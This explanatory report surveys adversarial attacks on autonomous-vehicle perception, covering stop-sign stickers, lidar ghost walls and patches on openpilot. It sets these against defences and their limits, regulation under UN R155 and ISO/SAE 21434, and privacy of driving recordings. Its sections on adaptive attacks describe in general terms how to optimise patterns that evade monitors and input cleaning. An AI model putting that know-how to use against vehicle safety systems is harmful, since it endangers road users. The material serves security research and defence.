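| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Calculated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
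| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car would very probably detect the sign once it was close. The paper that introduced SIB also presents an appearing attack, with a calculated success rate of 87.6%, almost twice that of the paper's hiding attack.

The memory explains only part of the rooftop result, because the one car without it also resisted every attack and the one car that the attacks misled has it. The low speed probably also made hiding harder. If a car can detect a sign from 50 metres away and needs one second to store it, it has about 22 chances to do so at 5 mph but fewer than four at 30 mph. A hiding attack with a 90% success rate at each chance would then succeed in about 10% of passes at 5 mph and two-thirds at 30 mph. The 6.67% figure may therefore be too low for normal traffic.

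### What independence leaves out

The formulas treat each chance as independent, but successive views of a sign are similar, like successive frames of a pedestrian, so their outcomes are correlated.

Suppose a hiding attack succeeds at 99% of chances on overcast days and 81% on sunny days, and half of all days are overcast. The average is still 90%. But over ten chances, the attack succeeds in 90% of passes on overcast days and 12% on sunny days, which is 51% overall rather than the 35% the formula gives. If all ten chances always had the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed in 90% of passes, and the appearing attack from the earlier example in only 10%. When outcomes depend on each other in this way, hiding attacks succeed more often than the formula predicts, and appearing attacks less often.

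On the roof, all three runs of each combination had the same outcome. This suggests that success depends heavily on conditions that stayed the same between runs, such as the car, the pattern and the sunshine.

An attacker can also try to make the car read one sign as another, for instance a 25 mph limit as 45 mph. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but they explain that the attack would have to work from far away if the car keeps its first reading in memory, and close to the sign if a later reading replaces the first.

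### False signs on two production cars

A newer test fits the prediction that appearing attacks often succeed. Ma and colleagues tried their disguised posters on production cars from two brands, with two sign types and ten passes per scenario. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of passes, while the posters misled the researchers' own detector in 83.3% of video frames. The rate per pass should be higher if a single detection is enough to make the car display the sign.

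The gap between 97% and 6.67% does not isolate the effect of memory, because the two studies used different attack methods and possibly different cars, and Ma and colleagues designed their attack to transfer well between models. In a simulation of a complete driving system, their attack also caused unnecessary emergency stops with a 100% success rate.

### Tracing an error from the sensor to the brakes

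For attacks on perception in general, Zhang and colleagues developed a graph that traces errors through the software, and used it to organise their survey of 121 papers. Its nodes are attacks, software errors and physical consequences, such as braking or a collision. The arrows between them can carry conditions, for example that the lidar result prevails in sensor fusion.

Each node also has rough ratings for properties such as how precisely the attacker controls the error, how continuously it occurs and how close it is to the vehicle, and simple rules determine how these ratings change from node to node. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames has at most medium continuity, but tracking can raise this to high by carrying the error through frames where the attack fails. An error can cause braking or a collision only if it is close to the vehicle, or if the prediction software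 forecasts that it soon will be.

The main example is a false moving vehicle created with lidar signals, which is more feasible than a false vehicle just ahead. It leads to hard braking in four steps:

1. The attacker creates a false vehicle further away and moves it slightly with each lidar scan.
2. The lidar model detects it in most scans, and the tracker connects the detections and estimates a speed.
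3. The prediction software extends this movement into the car's path.
4. The planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

Suppose the false vehicle appears 28 metres ahead and 10 metres to the side, and moves half a metre towards the car's lane with each scan. At ten scans a second, its apparent speed is 5 m/s, so the software predicts that it will be in the lane in two seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h would reach the same place at about that time, so it brakes, even though the attacker has created no false points directly in front of it.

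An attack that creates a false vehicle works only if sensor fusion does not correct the error. If a camera covering the same area shows an empty road, the software may discard the false vehicle. Researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 surveyed attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with sensor fusion, so most published success rates do not account for its effect.

Details of the software can also stop an error. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, smooths the recorded movement of objects and may skip prediction for those that hardly move. Earlier attacks targeted a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. An attack that makes a parked car appear to drift may therefore succeed on a chain of research models but fail on Apollo.

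Errors can also grow as they pass through a vehicle's software. In a trial on recorded drives, Zhang and colleagues switched the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the vehicle's existing track and started a new one, which was too short for the prediction software to use. In another trial, they delayed the lidar data by one second, and the fusion model missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. They inserted these errors directly into the data, so the trials do not show how easily an attacker could cause them on the road.

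The graph relies on expert judgement and does not give probabilities. Fifteen specialists each reviewed the graph for an attack they had published or knew well. At least 90% rated it correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% approved of how it represents uncertainty.

It also assumes separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. Zhang and colleagues exclude end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into a driving plan, and systems built on foundation models (large models trained for many tasks). Other papers study attacks on end-to-end driving. *AD²* (2026) considers an attacker with little knowledge of the system. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tests an attack meant to divert a vehicle to a place the attacker chooses, both in simulation and on a small robot car indoors.

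### What the driver and emergency braking can prevent

Openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system from Comma.ai, works at level 2 on more than 300 car models. It uses a single network to detect lanes and vehicles and to plan the car's path. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the image of the vehicle ahead in recorded video. When that vehicle was within 20 metres, the strongest attack caused an average distance error of 34 metres, while random noise caused an error of 0.3 metres.

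Whether such an error leads to a crash depends on what else can intervene. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) connected openpilot to a driving simulator in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. The car approached slower traffic at 50 mph (80 km/h) in six scenarios, such as a vehicle cutting in or braking suddenly.

The researchers changed the network's output by amounts taken from earlier patch experiments, rather than using real patches. One attack added 10 to 38 metres to the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead, another changed the curvature of the planned path by 3%, as a patch on the road might, and a third combined the two. They ran each attack 120 times, and without any intervention every run ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane.

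The table gives the share of these accidents that each intervention prevented. The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react. The command limits block acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking above 3.5 m/s².

| Intervention | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Emergency braking that uses the false data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
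| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident that a false distance would otherwise have caused. A calculation with the study's braking rules shows why sharing data made such a difference. Suppose a car travelling at 50 mph is just under 20 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 20 mph, or 8.9 m/s. The true time to collision is 2.2 seconds, so the system would brake fully. If the attack adds 38 metres to the measured distance, the calculated time rises to 6.5 seconds. At this speed, the first stage of braking starts only below 5.9 seconds, so the system does not brake.

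Steering errors were harder to correct because the car leaves its lane quickly. Without other safeguards, a driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of the accidents caused by false curvature, but one who took 3.5 seconds prevented only 40%. Emergency braking also prevented some of these accidents by stopping the car before it left the lane. On a dry road, the driver, the command limits and emergency braking based on false data together prevented 47% of these accidents. With three-quarters less friction, as on ice, they prevented 18%.

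More interventions did not always help. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents. Adding command limits lowered this to 38.3%, and adding emergency braking as well brought it back up to 51.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower figure for all three interventions mainly to emergency braking, which has priority over the driver and can interfere with steering back into the lane. Their results do not support this explanation, because the figure fell before they added emergency braking and rose afterwards.

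The researchers also tested a neural network that takes over the controls when its commands differ too much from openpilot's. It prevented between 23% and 40% of accidents, depending on the attack. It avoided nearly all collisions caused by a false distance, but the car often left its lane instead.

These percentages come from a simulation and are not crash rates for real roads. In the simulation, the patch always works when the car is in range, although Chen and colleagues note that only some patches cause unsafe driving. Openpilot also had an accident in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, 10 of them when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly. The simulated driver follows fixed rules and always reacts, while a real driver may be looking at a phone.

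### Evidence of attacks in public traffic

The researchers ran their tests on closed sites, in simulators or on recorded data. Their results help to show what an attacker could do, but estimating how often anyone attacks vehicle perception on public roads requires evidence from actual incidents.

To confirm an attack, investigators would need the car's recording and either the altered object or a trace of the false signal. They would also have to show that the car makes the error only when the alteration is present, and find evidence of intent, because a sticker put on a sign as a joke could cause the same error by accident. If the attacker used a projector, there may be nothing left to examine. Failed attacks are even harder to find because the car behaves normally, so crash reports would not include attempts like the 28 ineffective combinations on the car park roof.

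A lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attacks do not happen. Suppose 20 attacks succeed in a year and investigators have a 5% chance of recognising each one. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that they confirm none. If they had a 50% chance of recognising each attack, the probability would be about one in a million. The number of confirmed cases is hard to interpret unless investigators know how likely they are to recognise an attack.

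A lack of reports is stronger evidence that attacks are rare when their effects would be large and visible. If a poster made every passing car of one model brake hard, the carmaker's fleet data would probably show a cluster of events at that place. Several serious crashes at one junction would lead the police to inspect it. If neither happens over a long period, frequent attacks of this kind are unlikely.

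Even then, carmakers could not conclude that their vehicles resist attacks. Attackers may have had no reason to try, or may have found easier ways to cause harm. Two of the sticker patterns on the roof hid a stop sign from a production car in every run, and that weakness exists whether or not anyone has exploited it in traffic.

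## Detecting attacks and limiting their effect

A carmaker can defend against attacks such as the stickers in the car park test at several stages, from training the model to checking its output. Every known defence has drawbacks, and an attacker can get around each of them.

| Defence | Main cost | Attack that can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked examples | Longer training, often lower accuracy on normal images | A kind of change that was missing from the training |
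| Cleaning the input | Lost detail and a delay for each image | A pattern designed to survive the cleaning |
| Certified protection | Many runs of the model for each image | A larger patch, or more patches than the proof allows |
| Checks between sensors and over time | A second sensor, false alarms | An attack on both sensors, or a very gradual one |
| Dedicated attack detector | A further network, false alarms | A pattern that misleads the detector too |

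### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training repeats two steps. The software searches for the change to a training image that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct output for the changed image:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the change, S for the set of changes the search may use, and L for the loss. If the search for δ needs ten steps, each taking about as long as a normal training step, training takes about eleven times as long. In the car, the retrained model runs as fast as the old one.

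The training may not protect against changes outside S. In their 2025 re-test of attacks and defences, Chen and colleagues retrained a YOLOv8 stop sign detector on images attacked with RP2, one of the sticker methods from the car park, and tested it against FGSM, which changes the pixels slightly in the harmful direction. The retrained detector's mAP50 score was 41%, compared with 73% for the original under the same attack, so training against one attack had apparently made the detector more vulnerable to another. A detector trained on a mix of four attacks scored 89%.

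### Cleaning the input

Software can also try to remove an attack from the image before the perception model processes it. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. If eight of nine pixels have a brightness of about 100 and the attacker has raised the ninth to 255, the filter restores it to about 100. If a printed patch fills the whole neighbourhood, the middle value comes from the patch and the pattern largely survives.

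Other methods reduce the number of colour levels, which erases small changes, or randomly resize the image and add noise, which disturbs a finely tuned pattern. Another method rebuilds the whole image with a diffusion model, a network that can turn noisy images into realistic ones.

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on openpilot with their altered video of the vehicle ahead. The table gives the average error in the estimated distance to that vehicle under Auto-PGD, the strongest attack in this test. A positive error means that openpilot overestimates the distance.

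| Defence | Error within 20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | None |
| Median filter | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | About 20 ms |
| Fewer colour levels | 28.9 m | 0.9 m | About 20 ms |
| Random resizing and noise | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | About 20 ms |
| Diffusion model | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1–2 s |
| Training on a mix of attacks | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | None |

Random resizing removed most of the error at close range, but it made a vehicle 70 metres ahead appear about 49 metres away. The error was slightly larger when the image contained only harmless noise, so a car with this defence might brake needlessly in ordinary traffic. The diffusion model is far too slow, because a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres while the model repairs one image.

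Chen and colleagues consider training on a mix of attacks straightforward and effective, but warn that it can reduce accuracy at long range. Their evidence is an average error of −43 metres on images with random noise at distances of 60 to 80 metres. The same model's other three errors at that range are all below 1.5 metres, so this figure may be an outlier or a misprint.

The stop sign results are less convincing. Auto-PGD, usually a strong attack, left the undefended detector with a score of 95%, while random noise lowered it to 70%. An optimised attack that does less harm than noise was probably poorly matched to the detector, so good performance against it is weak evidence for a defence. The researchers also tested adversarial training on a stored pool of attacked images, without redesigning the attacks to defeat the retrained models.

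### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a given size can defeat it on a particular image. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, is an influential example for image classifiers. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, describe the method before extending it. It works by covering parts of the image:

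1. Engineers choose a set of masks so that, wherever a patch is, at least one mask covers it completely.
2. The classifier labels the full image and one copy for each mask. If all the labels agree, the system returns that label.
3. If a copy has a different label, the system adds each mask in turn to that copy. If the label never changes, the system returns it.
4. If no copy passes this test, the system returns the label of the full image.

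Suppose the classifier recognises a clean image of a stop sign under every pair of masks. The certificate then states:

if f(x with M₁ and M₂) = y for all masks M₁ and M₂, then g(x′) = y for every patched version x′

Here f is the classifier, g is the whole procedure and y is the label "stop sign". The proof relies on the mask that covers the patch. With this mask, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the classifier labels it "stop sign" and still does under any second mask. If all the labels agree in step 2, they must therefore be "stop sign". A false label cannot pass step 3, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the correct label.

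The proof does not depend on how the attacker designed the patch, so it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. But it covers only one image with one patch up to a maximum size, and only if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under all the masks. Several stickers on a sign may violate the one-patch condition, and a pattern projected over the whole sign violates the size limit. In a full camera image, a sticker that covers 2% of the picture at 20 metres covers 8% at 10 metres, so the proof can stop applying as the car approaches.

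The many runs also take time. With 36 masks, an ordinary image needs 37 runs of the classifier. At 5 milliseconds each, one after another, they take 0.185 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.6 metres. Checking the certificate requires 666 runs, one for each mask and each pair of masks, but engineers can do this on test images before release. *CertMask* (2025) presents a method in which the computation for certification grows only in proportion to the number of masks. It leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work.

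### Where certified protection stands now

Engineers normally calculate certificates on clean test images, but on the road it is unknown whether an image already contains a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that the earlier masking methods can never certify a successfully attacked image, even if they certified its clean version. These methods certify an image only if all its masked copies get the same label as the full image. After a successful attack, the full image gets a false label, but the copy whose mask covers the patch gets the correct one.

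MRCert solves this by using up to four masks at once, which allows for the patch already in the image and a possible second one. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos, it reached a certified accuracy of 35.1% for attacked images with patches 16 pixels wide. PatchCURE, the best earlier method in the comparison, certified none. A patch of this size covers only 0.5% of an image 224 pixels wide, a common size for such classifiers. The calculation is also slow, because certifying a clean image requires trying every combination of up to three masks. With 36 masks, that is 7,806 runs, or 39 seconds at 5 milliseconds each.

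Certified detection aims only to guarantee a warning rather than the correct label. The simplest version applies each mask to a separate copy of the image, labels every copy, and warns if any label differs from the full image's. It can certify an image only if every masked copy is labelled correctly, and leading methods fail to certify about one in four ImageNet images.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee with a method called HiCert, which also certifies an image if some copies have a false label, provided the classifier's confidence in those labels is low. HiCert must therefore warn about low confidence as well as disagreement. With patches covering 2% of the image, its certified accuracy was 0.1 percentage points below normal accuracy, compared with 9.1 points for the best earlier method.

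This protection also produces warnings about images that nobody has attacked. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes frequent use of the fallback as a general weakness of certified detection. Zhou and colleagues accept more warnings because they put safety before availability. A luggage checkpoint can send a doubtful item to a person, but a car that slows down at every doubtful image may itself cause danger.

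All of these results concern classifiers, but a pedestrian detector also has to locate each person. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), DetectorGuard was the first framework to offer provable protection for object detectors against patches that hide objects. It adds a robust classifier that raises an alarm when it finds signs of an object where the detector has no matching box. It changed normal accuracy by less than 1% in tests that included KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. The guarantee covers only hiding attacks, and only those objects for which the proof succeeds. No published test appears to show certified protection working in a production car.

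### An inertial check against false lidar signals

Cars can also detect an attack by comparing two sources of information that an attacker is unlikely to control at the same time. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the car's lidar-based estimate of its own position.

One attack on lidar localisation uses laser pulses to create a false wall that moves towards or away from the car. It works among buildings and indoors, whereas the same researchers' earlier attack worked best in places with few buildings. The wall cannot move too fast, because the localisation software ignores points that have moved too far since the last scan. In simulation, the wall moved from 1 to 50 metres away in five seconds. At ten scans a second, this is 0.98 metres per scan, just within a limit of 1 metre. The attack caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials,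 compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall. In an indoor test with a real lidar on a small sensor platform, it succeeded in nearly all trials.

The defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the movement calculated from the lidar with the movement measured by inertial sensors and wheel rotation, which a false laser signal does not affect:

D = w₁ × direction error + w₂ × speed error

If D exceeds a threshold, the car discards the lidar position and continues from its last trusted position using only the inertial and wheel sensors. When the attack ends, the software restarts lidar localisation and connects the new path to the old one. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the system detected 97% of the errors that the attack caused. Nagata and colleagues tested the attack, but not the defence, on real equipment.

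Inertial navigation helps only for a short time because its errors accumulate. If the estimated heading is wrong by 0.1 degrees, a car at 50 km/h drifts 0.29 metres in 12 seconds, which can be enough to put it on the lane line. With an error of 1 degree, the same drift takes 1.2 seconds. The software also assumes that the car's speed stays constant between the alarm and the restart, which would be wrong if the car brakes in response to the alarm.

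An attacker who knows about the check could shift the position slowly enough to avoid an alarm. If the threshold tolerates a speed error of 0.2 m/s, for example, the position could be wrong by 2 metres after ten seconds. Nagata and colleagues did not test such an attack. They acknowledge that the weights are hard to choose for an unknown route, and recommend lidars that vary the timing of their pulses as another defence. Neither defence protects the detection of pedestrians or vehicles.

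### AD² and its driving test

A dedicated detector is a separate network trained to recognise attacked images. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents one for end-to-end driving systems, which often have no object list for a monitor to check.

The researchers first measured how much harm the attacks do by having two published systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, drive a 1,130-metre route in dense traffic in the driving simulator CARLA. They imitated three attacks on the cameras and left the other sensors untouched. One attack uses sound waves to blur the image, one uses electromagnetic interference to produce coloured strips, and one adds small digital changes that make a detector report objects that are not there.

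The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. The table shows the scores under the blur attack.

| Blurred images | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Transfuser's score of 36 on a completed route would fit two collisions with other vehicles, since two penalty factors of 0.6 multiply to 0.36. At 20 images a second, blurring every 11th image affects fewer than two images a second, so an attack can be dangerous without being continuous.

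The results for the other attacks are erratic. Interfuser, which had run out of time without an attack, scored 100 in some runs with interference. The researchers tested one route and reported one score per setting, so small differences may be due to chance. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to be explained by chance.

The AD² detector takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One part of the detector then compares the cameras with each other, and another compares the two moments. The detector outputs one of four classes: normal, blur, interference or ghost objects.

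Sahu and colleagues trained the AD² detector on 11,210 samples and tested it on 4,450 from a different route. It classified every test sample correctly, while CyberDet, an earlier detector, reached 98.1% accuracy. AD² took only 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card and had about a twentieth as many weights as CyberDet.

A perfect score in this test does not mean the detector would be perfect on the road. The same three simulated attacks appear in training and testing, and the detector has no class for an unknown attack. The test included 1,780 normal samples, so the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%. At 20 checks a second, that upper limit would produce about 121 false alarms an hour. Raindrops on one camera could also look like an attack, because they make the overlapping images inconsistent.

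Sahu and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector. They argue that attacks using sound or interference would have difficulty evading it because an attacker cannot control either precisely. This is plausible for those two attacks but not for the ghost objects, which require digital changes to the image. An attacker who can change individual pixels can also optimise them against the detector. The researchers did not connect AD² to a fallback, so they have not shown that its alarms would prevent a crash.

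### Why a monitor for unusual inputs can miss an attack

A monitor that flags unusual inputs may miss an attack, because an image can change the model's output and still look ordinary. For example, a detector might report a poster designed to resemble street art as a stop sign, but the monitor may not flag the poster because street art is common in cities.

Sahu and colleagues tested two out-of-distribution methods on their three attacks. Both recognised all the blurred images, but labelled almost everything else as interference, including nearly all the normal images. Interference and ghost objects changed the driving, but the measure these methods used did not separate the affected images from ordinary street scenes.

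If the attacker knows the monitor, they can include its score in the design of the attack:

maximise over δ in S: L( f(x + δ), y ) − λ × s(x + δ)

Here, s is the monitor's score, which is higher for more unusual images, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding an alarm. The search then favours changes that mislead the model and keep the monitor's score low. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. The method also works against input cleaning, because the attacker can run the cleaning software during the search and keep only patterns that still mislead the model after cleaning.

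Even without such a calculation, an attacker can use trial and error. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attack patterns. An attacker who owns the same car and tries 20 independent patterns has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one it misses. The attacker can then print that pattern as often as they like, so the 95% detection rate no longer describes the risk on the road.

Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods in a 2017 study that Sahu and colleagues cite. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 11 more recent defences with 13 patch attacks on 11 object detectors. Adaptive attacks could substantially bypass the defences, though those with complex or random components, or based on properties common to all patches, resisted these attacks better. The paper also reports that a defence's accuracy in locating patches is a poor measure of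 its value, and that how well the detector then finds the attacked object matters more.

In a fair test, therefore, the attacker knows the defence's design and has enough time to optimise against it. Keeping the design secret may delay real attackers, but a carmaker cannot rely on secrecy, because anyone can buy the car and experiment on it.

### Special defences or more redundancy

Engineers could spend the money for attack detection on a second sensor or better emergency braking instead, which also help when there is no attack, such as on a rainy night. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident that a false distance would have caused, even though it did not detect the attack.

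The case for redundancy depends largely on attacks being rare. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 dangerous errors a year from ordinary causes and 10 from attacks. Redundancy that prevents half of both kinds would prevent 505 errors a year, while a detector that stops 90% of attacks would prevent 9. If the number of ordinary errors stayed the same, the detector would prevent more errors than redundancy only if attacks caused more than 1,250 a year.

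The argument for special defences is that attacks can suddenly become more common. Once someone publishes a pattern that works on a popular car, others can copy it, and adding radar to cars already on the road is expensive. Redundancy also doesn't stop every attack. In the same simulations, independent emergency braking was much less effective against false road curvature. Transfuser combines cameras with lidar, but its score still collapsed when only the cameras were attacked. A second sensor gives little protection if one network merges all the data and nothing checks the result independently. Interfuser has a separate safety controller, and its score generally fell less.

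On present evidence, independent braking and a separate check on the planned path deserve funding first. Special defences are most useful where only the camera can supply the information, such as the number on a temporary speed limit sign. Training on attacked images is worth considering there because it adds no delay in the car, but engineers have to check how it affects accuracy on normal images.

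### From a suspected attack to an update

Suppose several cars of the same type brake hard at the same junction, and the recordings show a new poster where the perception model detected a stop sign.

Besides the usual video clip, each car needs to log any monitor scores and at least a few full-quality images, because strong video compression may remove the fine detail of an adversarial pattern.

**Report.** The monitoring team has to tell the security team about possible attacks, because the security team may otherwise never receive a case that looks like an ordinary false positive. Drivers, the police and outside researchers also need a way to report suspicious objects.

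If a model detects a false stop sign at a junction and engineers suspect a poster there, they run the model on the recording again with the poster covered. If the false stop sign disappears, they replace the poster in the recording with others of the same size and colour. If the model errs only with the original, the poster's pattern is probably the cause. Engineers can confirm this by driving past the junction with and without the poster, but they still do not know whether someone designed it as an attack.

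**Containment.** The carmaker can ask the authorities to photograph and remove the poster. Until then, it can restrict the function at that junction or require a detected stop sign to be on the map before the car reacts. But the map may lack a new sign, and an attacker could put up posters to make carmakers switch off the function.

Engineers retrain the model or change the software, then test it against the original poster and new patterns designed for the updated version. The update must also pass the usual regression tests and comply with the rules for software updates, so this can take weeks.

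Dede, Hamon and colleagues wrote the 2021 report *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* for the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre. It recommends that the automotive industry prepare incident response plans and practise them in simulated incidents. It also calls for security checks on models and data throughout their life, not only during development.

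### What UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 require

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in countries that apply it. In the EU, it has covered all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. For each vehicle type, it has to assess the risks, reduce them and test whether its measures work. After sale, it must monitor for attacks and new weaknesses, respond to them within a reasonable time, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The vehicle must also provide data for analysing attempted and successful attacks.

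ISO/SAE 21434 is a voluntary standard that describes how to organise this work, and carmakers commonly use it to prepare for approval. Its central method is threat analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers list what needs protection, describe how an attacker could harm it, rate each attack's impact and feasibility, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

It is less clear whether these rules cover an altered road sign, because the attacker does not break into a computer. Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and most threats in its annex concern data connections, servers and software. But the annex also lists manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor, which does not involve breaking into a computer either. The regulation also requires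 manufacturers to consider any other relevant risk. On this reading, an altered sign belongs in the risk assessment, although the regulation does not name it or prescribe a test for it.

Pavlitska and colleagues show how the ISO/SAE method can cover such attacks. In one of their scenarios, a sticker on a vehicle makes the model report an empty road. They rate the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close, and the overall risk as high. They suggest adversarial training and tests of physical robustness as remedies. They classify another attack, a crafted object placed in the scene, as a violation of sensor data integrity. That classification is debatable, since the camera records the object correctly and the error arises in the model.

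ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity, so if the security team also regards an adversarial sticker as outside its field, there may be nobody in the company responsible for it.

### Do companies watch for attacks?

For *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about attacks on machine learning. Nearly half had not heard of such attacks. None monitored their models for them, and only one had put a defence in place. Some compared recent data with older data or tracked accuracy. These checks might reveal a large attack on the training data but would probably miss a single altered input.

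The participants named obstacles including a lack of time, money and ready-made tools, and defences that reduce accuracy. Responsibility was often unclear, and several participants worked separately from their company's security staff. Carmakers could plausibly face the same problems, but the interviews are not evidence about vehicle perception. The researchers recruited through a freelancing platform, and the only participant listed as doing automotive work used machine learning to forecast finances and detect faulty parts.

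In the practitioner survey reported in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 26% of the follow-up responses raised concerns about attacks, and 84% of those respondents worked in academia. These percentages would fit 19 responses out of 73, with 16 of the 19 from academics. The study concludes that industry is less concerned, but this depends on how many of the other respondents were also academics. Some respondents also objected that adversarial training can cause delays in the car. Chen and colleagues found no such delay in their re-test, so part of the resistance may come from a misunderstanding.

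No carmaker appears to have published how often it checks its perception models for attacks or what it has found. The annual reports under Regulation 155 may contain some of this information, but they go to the approval authorities rather than the public.

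## Protecting the data that vehicles collect

When a model misses a pedestrian, the recording that helps engineers find out why is also personal data about that pedestrian. Laws in Europe and China limit what the carmaker may do with it.

### One clip, from the camera to deletion

A car that brakes hard at a crossing might save 20 seconds of video from eight cameras. More people can see the clip at each step of its handling until someone deletes it.

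| Step | Whose data the clip holds | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording in the car | Passers-by and other drivers; also the people in the car if it has a cabin camera | Usually nobody, or the owner if the car saves video for them |
| Upload and selection | The same people, plus the owner, through the vehicle's identity and location | The carmaker's monitoring team and anyone with access to its cloud storage |
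| Labelling | Everyone still recognisable in the images | Annotators at a supplier, often in another country |
| Training and testing | The same people | Engineers, although software does most of the processing |
| Archive and deletion | The same people | Administrators, and partners that hold a copy |

The carmaker can pseudonymise the clip before passing it on by replacing the vehicle's identification number with a code. Anyone with the list of codes can reverse this, and so can someone who notices that the car leaves the same house every morning.

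Labelling the data involves more outsiders than any other step. Heyn and colleagues describe an industry of data and annotation companies that work for carmakers, and warn that crowd-working platforms can obscure how the annotation is done. A carmaker that uses one may not know who has watched its clips.

How much annotators see depends on when the company blurs the images. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a set of driving videos, selected short clips, blurred faces and number plates automatically and then reviewed the result. *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset from fixed traffic cameras, had volunteers label the original images and blurred them afterwards, because small objects are easier to label accurately in a sharp picture. The public receives blurred images in both cases, but the *BMD-45* volunteers saw the faces.

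### Three documented cases

In April 2023 Reuters reported that groups of Tesla employees had shared customers' recordings through an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Former employees, who remained anonymous, described a video of a naked man approaching a car and another of a car hitting a child on a bicycle. Some said their work software could show where a recording was made, although Tesla had told customers that camera recordings stayed anonymous. Staff had access to the images because they needed them for their work, and the controls did not stop them from passing the images on. Reuters could not establish how widespread the sharing was. A Tesla owner filed a proposed class action within days of the report.

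In the second case, Austrian police stopped a Volkswagen test car near Salzburg in 2019. The car was filming traffic for the development of a driver assistance system. The data protection authority of Lower Saxony found that the car lacked signs to tell other road users about the cameras, that Volkswagen had no data processing contract with the company that drove the car, and that it had not assessed the risks beforehand. Volkswagen accepted a fine of 1.1 million euros in 2022, although nobody had leaked or misused a recording.

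In the third case, which involved no camera images, the magazine Der Spiegel and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, revealed in December 2024 that data from about 800,000 of the Volkswagen group's electric cars had been accessible on the internet for months. The data included precise locations for about 460,000 of the cars. Cariad, the group's software company, had misconfigured its systems, which let outsiders obtain the keys to its cloud storage. After the club warned it, Cariad closed the gap and said it had no evidence that anyone else had accessed the data. A similar mistake could expose video clips if a company kept them in the same kind of storage.

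### What the GDPR requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, the carmaker is the controller of the clip because it decides why and how the clip is used. The labelling supplier is normally a processor, which may use the clip only on the carmaker's instructions and under a written contract.

The controller needs a legal basis for each use. Carmakers cannot ask every passer-by for consent, so they generally rely on legitimate interests. This basis requires that the carmaker has a lawful interest, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the interests of the people in the clip do not outweigh it. Finding failures in a pedestrian detector is a strong interest because it protects the same group of people the cameras film. Necessity is harder to show, because engineers do not need the original images if they could find the failure in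 blurred ones.

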